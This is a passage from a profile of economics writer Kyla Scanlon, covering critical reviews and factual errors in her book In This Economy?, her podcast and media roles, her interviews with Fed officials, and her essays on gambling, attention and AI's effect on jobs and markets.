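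Interest rates raise the same difficulty. Paul Volcker's Fed brought inflation down between 1979 and 1982 but caused a severe recession, so some people suffered for a benefit that others enjoyed. In her introduction, Scanlon defines economics as "the study of change". Textbooks more often define it as the study of how people use scarce resources, which is duller but puts such conflicts at the center.

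### Reviews

Trade reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly's review, *In This Economy?* (2024), called it an "ideal primer" for people who glaze over at the words "debt ceiling", but found its exclamation marks annoying. Kirkus Reviews' *In This Economy?* described it as an accessible, left-leaning overview and praised its explanation of recessions. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *In This Economy, by Kyla Scanlon* (2024), said it was the first popular economics book he had seen that "takes 2024 seriously". He also thought economists had neglected vibes, which he prefers to call "cultural contagion". Cowen introduced himself as a big fan, so his praise counts for a little less than that of a reviewer new to her work.

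Every's review, *Vibes Are a Legitimate Economic Indicator*, is more useful because it is both warm and critical. The reviewer thought Scanlon's study of vibes was the most inventive part of the book and saw it as the first update of Keynes for the age of algorithms. This gives her too much credit, because Macaulay and Song, whose paper she had cited in 2022, were already measuring how news stories affected the mood of Twitter users.

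Every's main criticism is that Scanlon sometimes presents feelings as facts. The reviewer cites the end of the labor chapter, where she writes that AI is approaching at "an unimaginable pace", that this is "terrifying" and that it is part of why things feel so weird. The reviewer wanted her either to argue the point or to leave it out. The criticism is fair, though the example is not the clearest one available, because Scanlon says in the same passage that nobody knows the full consequences. She does not, however, support her claim that AI was already affecting the public mood. A newer edition from Penguin Random House has an afterword on tariffs and AI.

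Other critics objected to the policy chapters, for different reasons. The New Zealand economist enjoyed the early chapters on vibes and was disappointed that Scanlon largely forgot the idea when she turned to housing and immigration. The critical NetGalley reader was tired of vibes by then and thought the explainer had turned into social commentary. This reader also noticed that the level of explanation varies. Scanlon compares the economy to a children's game of castles, but defines interest rate swaps as contracts "which involve swapping interest rates". The economist's objection is stronger. An introductory book can argue for policies, but if vibes matter as much as Scanlon says, they should affect whether a housing reform succeeds.

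### The dollar castle

Miao reports that page 6 of the book contained an error about exchange rates. She doesn't say what it was, but it was almost certainly a sentence that the NetGalley reader quotes from the section on the dollar's castle. Scanlon says there that a strong dollar makes Chinese imports more expensive for Americans, who therefore buy less from China.

In fact, a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper for Americans. If a Chinese factory sells a fan for 70 yuan, it costs an American importer $10 when a dollar buys 7 yuan, but $8.75 when a dollar buys 8, so Americans will tend to buy more of them. Scanlon's error seems to be a slip rather than a misunderstanding, because later in the book she correctly says that a strong dollar helps American tourists abroad, which is true for the same reason. Still, she tells readers in her introduction that most of economics is intuitive, and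 here intuition misleads, because "strong" sounds like "expensive".

Scanlon apologized for the mistake in a video and offered a corrected passage that readers could print and tape into their copies. She told Miao she was devastated, and that a young woman in her field is already "skating on thin ice" with her credibility. Another NetGalley reader, who mentions a correction near the start of the book, thought better of her for apologizing.

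The printout dealt with one page, and reviewers found other mistakes:

- She defines net exports as imports minus exports, which is backwards and would turn America's trade deficit into a surplus.
- She writes that some British government bonds fell 250% in price, although no bond can lose more than 100%.
- She says that a headline about inflation falling to 3% means that it fell three percent. She explained the same point correctly to SUCCESS, saying that prices were still going up, only more slowly.
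- She credits the 2% inflation target to Arthur Grimes, "the Labour Party finance minister" of New Zealand in the 1980s. Grimes was never a member of parliament, as the New Zealand economist confirmed by asking him, and the reviewer thinks that she meant Roger Douglas.

The economist would not recommend the book even to younger students, for fear that it would mislead them. That verdict is harsh on the book as a whole, but the errors are serious in a book for beginners, who are least able to spot them. An economist reading the proofs would probably have caught most of them.

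### The bestseller list

Penguin Random House calls *In This Economy?* a New York Times bestseller but names neither the list nor the date. The newspaper publishes several lists, divided by format and subject, so readers can infer little about the book's sales from the label alone. A copy of the publisher's page from December 2024 doesn't have the label, so the book probably reached a list later. The label now appears next to praise from Jon Stewart, who interviewed Scanlon about the book on The Daily Show on 14 July 2025. The most likely explanation is that the interview put the book on a list more than a year after publication.

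## Podcast, press, television and policy roles

Scanlon had been hosting her own podcast, *Let's Appreciate*, for years when she went on The Daily Show in July 2025. The podcast's directory page on Play Podcasts lists 195 episodes. Some are interviews, many are audio versions of newsletter essays, and others explain a single subject, such as a dockworkers' strike, dating apps or the business behind the children's cartoon Bluey.

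Scanlon now releases episodes and newsletters less often. The directory lists 21 episodes between late February and December 2024 but only six in 2025. An older biography from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs describes her newsletter as weekly, and she now calls it monthly. The most likely reason for the slowdown is that other outlets now take up more of her time. Kyla's Newsletter still had over 157,000 subscribers in May 2026, about three times as many as in November 2023.

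### Newspapers, magazines and CNN

Scanlon's newspaper work goes back to the vibecession essay of 2022. The Chicago Council's biography also lists work for Bloomberg, New York Magazine and the Financial Times, and Penguin Random House's Canadian site describes her as a "Bloomberg contributor". Neither gives dates. Bloomberg Opinion was one of her early sponsors, so some of her Bloomberg work may have been paid videos rather than columns. By 2026 she was writing monthly for the New York Times Opinion section, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men.

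In April 2026 she published an essay there called "Why the Stock Market Makes No Sense Right Now". Axios noted that she used terms like the "Greenspan put", the belief that the Fed will rescue investors when share prices fall, and the "taper tantrum", the 2013 jump in bond yields after the Fed talked about buying fewer bonds. She promoted the essay on Instagram by wishing that she too were "free from the burden of reality". Axios described her as a bridge between the old media and people who live online, which seems right. It also said that ambitious young employees read her instead of the Wall Street Journal, but gave no figures.

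Scanlon also makes a monthly video with the magazine Foreign Policy. She announced live shows for spring 2026 with Marketplace's Kai Ryssdal in Los Angeles and with NPR's Planet Money team in Boulder and Albuquerque.

On 16 June 2026, CNN (2026) announced that Scanlon had joined the network as a contributor and economic analyst. As in her earlier work, she mainly makes explainers, now for CNN Business, which runs them on several platforms. Roush (2026), in *CNN hires Scanlon to create financial content*, quotes Variety's Brian Steinberg on why networks want people like her: young people get less of their news from television, CNN is building a subscription service for audiences on their phones, and creators usually cost less than traditional journalists. Her title, "economic analyst", avoids the word "economist", a label she refuses.

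Barron's named Scanlon one of the 100 most influential women in US finance in 2024 and 2025, and Time included her in its TIME100 Creators list.

### Interviews with officials

Scanlon's policy work consists of interviewing officials and holding fellowships. The biographies from CNN and her two fellowships don't mention her advising a government or testifying before a legislature. When The Wall Street Journal called her an "economic adviser" in a headline, it meant an adviser to Gen Z.

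Her guests since 2024 include four of the Fed's twelve regional presidents.

| Date published | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2024 | Wally Adeyemo, deputy Treasury secretary | The housing shortage |
| 25 June 2024 | Wally Adeyemo | New Treasury housing measures |
| 2 July 2024 | Austan Goolsbee, Chicago Fed | Economic data and the Fed's next steps |
| 14 August 2024 | Jared Bernstein, Council of Economic Advisers | Inflation, jobs and housing |
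| 25 November 2024 | Mary Daly, San Francisco Fed | Why everything still feels expensive |
| 3 September 2025 | Beth Hammack, Cleveland Fed | Fed independence and persistent inflation |
| 9 October 2025 | Austan Goolsbee | Measuring the job market with unclear data |
| 9 January 2026 | Mary Daly and Tom Barkin, Richmond Fed | Uncertainty, sentiment and AI |

Bernstein, whose later research tested the idea of a vibecession, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Scanlon interviewed him. The 25-minute episode included a colleague from the National Economic Council and also touched on child care, elder care, wealth inequality and trade, which is a lot to cover in that time. The election was less than three months away, so the White House had its own reasons to want a young audience.

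The risk of promotion is clearest in the second Adeyemo interview, which lasted 11 minutes. Scanlon's notes call the Treasury's housing policies "innovative" and Minneapolis's zoning reforms "groundbreaking", which is generous toward an official who had come to talk about those policies. Her questions for Daly that November were harder. Her notes for Let's Appreciate list five things she wanted to understand, including whether the Fed could "actually fix this".

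### What Daly and Barkin told her

The lightly edited transcript in Scanlon (2026), *San Francisco Fed President Mary Daly and Richmond Fed President Tom Barkin*, illustrates how she works. She had read her guests' recent writing and began with a blog post in which Daly compared the present with the 1970s and the 1990s.

Inflation was above target in both the 1970s and the 1990s. In the 1970s, Daly said, policymakers tried to support a weakening job market and missed a slowdown in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. The economy could not meet the extra demand, and inflation took off. In the 1990s inflation was around 3%, but policymakers waited before raising rates because they suspected that computers would increase productivity, which would let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices. In early 2026 the Fed again faced above-target inflation and a slowing job market,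 and AI might or might not raise productivity as computers had. Scanlon asked what would warn people that the 1970s were coming back. Daly named inflation expectations and said they were barely moving over the medium and longer run.

Scanlon then told Barkin that the economy was "very strong on paper" while sentiment had struggled. This is hard to reconcile with her remark to Scott Alexander, around the same time, that the data had worsened. She said much the same in an interview with the journalist Jessica Yellin before the Iran war. In *everyone says the economy is fine*, Yellin summarizes Scanlon's new worry as a softening economy with officials cheering it on.

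Barkin replied that spending used to follow sentiment, but that the link "got unbound in 2022", which counts against Scanlon's 2022 theory about gloom and spending. He blamed the low mood first on prices and then, in what he called speculation, on the stream of bad news on people's phones. Daly said that research from her own bank and elsewhere supported him. Scanlon did not challenge her, though G. Elliott Morris's poll suggests the evidence is weaker than Daly made it sound.

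Her best questions were about who was spending and what was growing. Barkin had written about a restaurant that lost customers on days when the stock market fell, and she asked him what that meant for an economy that relies on high earners. Later she asked Daly about job growth that came mostly from healthcare and economic growth that came partly from AI. Barkin connected the two subjects, saying that AI was driving investment, while people who felt wealthy because of a stock market full of AI companies were driving consumption. "It feels like it's just one little domino," Scanlon said. The two supports for the economy may therefore be one, since companies would cut investment and shareholders would cut spending at the same time if enthusiasm for AI faded.

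Scanlon didn't ask either president where interest rates should go next, and neither said. Daly said that the Fed was "fine tuning" and that rates were close to neutral, the level that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. She also explained the phrase "data dependent", which Fed officials began to use about themselves after the 2008 crisis to show that they had no fixed schedule for raising rates. Daly said that officials act on a forecast, which one month's number may hardly change, although many people now take the phrase to mean that the next inflation figure determines the next move.

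### Who benefits from the interviews?

Barkin complained that commentators turn the Fed's forecasts into promises. When Scanlon asked how to break the habit, he said her podcast was "a good start". Daly agreed and said she hoped people might get something positive after ten gloomy notifications. The San Francisco Fed promoted the interview on its website. The podcast gives officials half an hour to explain themselves in their own words to people who would probably never read a Fed speech. Daly has done three interviews with Scanlon since 2022, which suggests that she finds the setting comfortable.

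The audience for Scanlon's Fed interviews may be smaller than her follower count implies. On her newsletter's archive page in spring 2026, the three interviews published since September averaged about 190 likes, while the nine essays published around them averaged about 1,020. Substack likes don't count podcast listeners or people who saw a clip, but her readers clearly respond more to her own arguments than to her guests.

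As an interviewer, Scanlon asks about consequences. When Barkin said that uncertainty would persist, she asked what that meant for "the everyday person". He answered that people might want "a few more assets" in their pocket. That is not much use to somebody who has none, and a tougher interviewer would have told him so.

Scanlon also did little to challenge Daly's use of construction cranes as an economic indicator. Daly counts cranes when she travels, because people who say they are gloomy may still be building, and she had seen plenty in Utah after the tariff announcements. Scanlon, who photographs cranes herself, called them a "really good regional economic indicator" and ended her written comments by recommending some positivity, "even if it's just counting some cranes!" But a crane reflects a decision that a developer made months earlier, and a half-finished building is expensive to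 abandon. Daly would reply that cranes also cost money to operate, so a moving one means the developer still wants the building, but that only partly answers the objection.

On the whole, officials benefit more than listeners do, because they reach a new audience at little risk. Listeners still learn things that a report on the latest rate decision would leave out. Barkin's warning about AI and wealthy consumers is the best example.

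### Two fellowships

Some time after May 2025, Scanlon became a senior fellow at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university center that develops policy proposals on subjects such as competition and industrial policy. The center's *Sameera Fazili, Andrew Hammond, Kyla Scanlon, and Joel Thayer Join Vanderbilt Policy* lists her subject as "economic policy broadly", while the other new fellows have more specific ones: supply chains, antipoverty programs, and free speech and social media regulation. Fazili had been deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, and Hammond and Thayer are lawyers. Scanlon's expertise is in reaching the public, which may well be why the center wanted her. She was still a senior fellow in September 2026, according to the center's *Leadership and Staff* page.

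Her fellowship at the American Institute for Boys and Men has a narrower subject, "Boys & Men Online", and is more clearly related to her recent work, especially on gambling.

### Gambling, attention and starting a career

In June 2025, Scanlon interviewed the historian Jonathan Cohen in *Gamblemerica* about sports betting, which was illegal in most states until a 2018 Supreme Court decision. She contrasted a casual bettor, who might back his favorite team, with a man named Kyle, one of the 3% of users who, by her account, sustain a billion-dollar business, including its celebrity endorsements and stadium names.

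A year later she joined an institute webinar with Cohen, who leads the institute's gambling policy work, and Matt King, who runs the betting business of the sports company Fanatics. Edelstein (2026), in *The Gamblification Of Everything Is Here, And Nobody's Doing Much About It*, reports that Scanlon compared young people's attitude to risk to a barbell, with people who treat gambling like a job at one end and people so worried about the economy that they avoid all risk at the other. She thought both groups were reacting to insecurity, and said that people who told her about their betting had usually lost a job.

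King said that hardly any of his customers bet to make money, and that most thought of a $5 bet as like buying a movie ticket. He has far more data than Scanlon but also a business to protect. They may have been describing different people, since she was talking partly about prediction markets, where users trade on the outcome of events. She cited a Wall Street Journal analysis that found about 70% of users lose money on one such market, Polymarket. Insecurity could help explain who gambles heavily, but it explains less well why gambling has spread so far. Legalization and the smartphone, which Cohen and King brought up, fit the timing better.

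Scanlon has applied the word "gambling" more and more widely. Kyla's Newsletter published an essay on the "casino economy" in October 2025, "Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy" in December, and an essay on speculation and nostalgia in February 2026. Wolsky, in *Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy*, summarizes the December essay as an argument that costly essentials and an overload of digital information have together destroyed people's trust in institutions and in each other. Scanlon's book also blames both hardship and information for the bad mood. By the time of the December essay, Scanlon had spent 40 weeks of the year traveling.

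Attention is her other large subject. On The Ezra Klein Show in 2025, she described it as a new kind of economic infrastructure, according to Metacast's *How the Attention Economy Is Devouring Gen Z*. In this view, whoever captures attention can turn it into money or power. The examples include Donald Trump, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, crypto, venture capital for AI and young people's career choices. The conversation also covered digital life having too little friction and a return to the more complicated physical world. Her claim works well for a meme coin, which has little value beyond the attention it gets, but it explains less about a highly profitable company, whose shares would be worth something even if nobody talked about them.

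Scanlon released her longest recent piece on young people's prospects, *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?* (2026), as a podcast on 28 May. She begins by defending graduates who booed commencement speakers for praising AI. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6%, up from 3.6% before the pandemic. She cites a paper on "lost cohorts", in which firms use AI for junior work, hire fewer juniors and later run short of experienced staff. But she also cites a study of 243 million hires that points to remote work as the likelier cause of the drop in entry-level hiring, because it made juniors harder to supervise and train. She deserves credit for including the second study, since it weakens the story her title suggests.

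She compares the graduates' situation with her own in 2019, when she applied for more than 150 jobs and heard back from five or six. She writes that she got her job because a recruiter had noticed her blog. Elsewhere she has credited a blind résumé, though both could have helped.

### AI in the stock market and at work

In "AI Is the Market, and the Market Is the Government", published on 8 October 2025, Scanlon argued that the stock market had become a political actor. halalmoney, a reader who posted excerpts online, quotes her description of a loop in which rising markets keep the public confident, confidence lowers political risk, and lower risk lifts markets again. AI keeps share prices high, and the administration protects the system that supports it. Rosano, another reader who shared excerpts, includes her conclusion that "speculation has become governance". She also noted that gold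 was rising along with shares, which she took to mean that some investors believed in the AI story while others feared a breakdown. The link between rising markets and public confidence is the weak part of the loop. High share prices may reassure people who own a lot of shares, but they did not prevent the record low in consumer sentiment in April 2026.

Her May 2026 essay argues that the evidence on AI and jobs is mixed and that most people who claim certainty are selling something. She borrows a test from the economist Alex Imas, who counts the distinct tasks in a job. If AI can do one of a job's two tasks, the employer may no longer need the worker. If it can do one of seven, the worker has more time for the other six and may become more valuable. Scanlon also asks how tightly the tasks depend on each other and how much it costs to run AI on them, and concludes that customer service, document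 processing and entry-level analysis are most at risk. Cost is the least reliable of the three protections because it can fall, and she reports Nvidia's statement that a new chip had cut some providers' costs tenfold. She is more persuasive about the people who do lose their jobs, some of whom may never catch up even if the economy as a whole adjusts well. Goldman Sachs economists found in four decades of data that, ten years after losing their jobs to technology, workers had earnings nearly 10 percentage points behind those of workers who were never displaced.

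### A second book and a new show

In mid-November 2026, *Making economics make sense*, the front page of Scanlon's website, gave the publication date of her second book as "fall 2027 for now", but no title or subject. The paperback of *In This Economy?*, with its new afterword, was already on sale. Under the heading "Listen", Scanlon promised "a new show, coming soon!" and no longer listed Let's Appreciate. Her videos had a separate heading, "Watch", so the new show is more likely to be a podcast than a television program.
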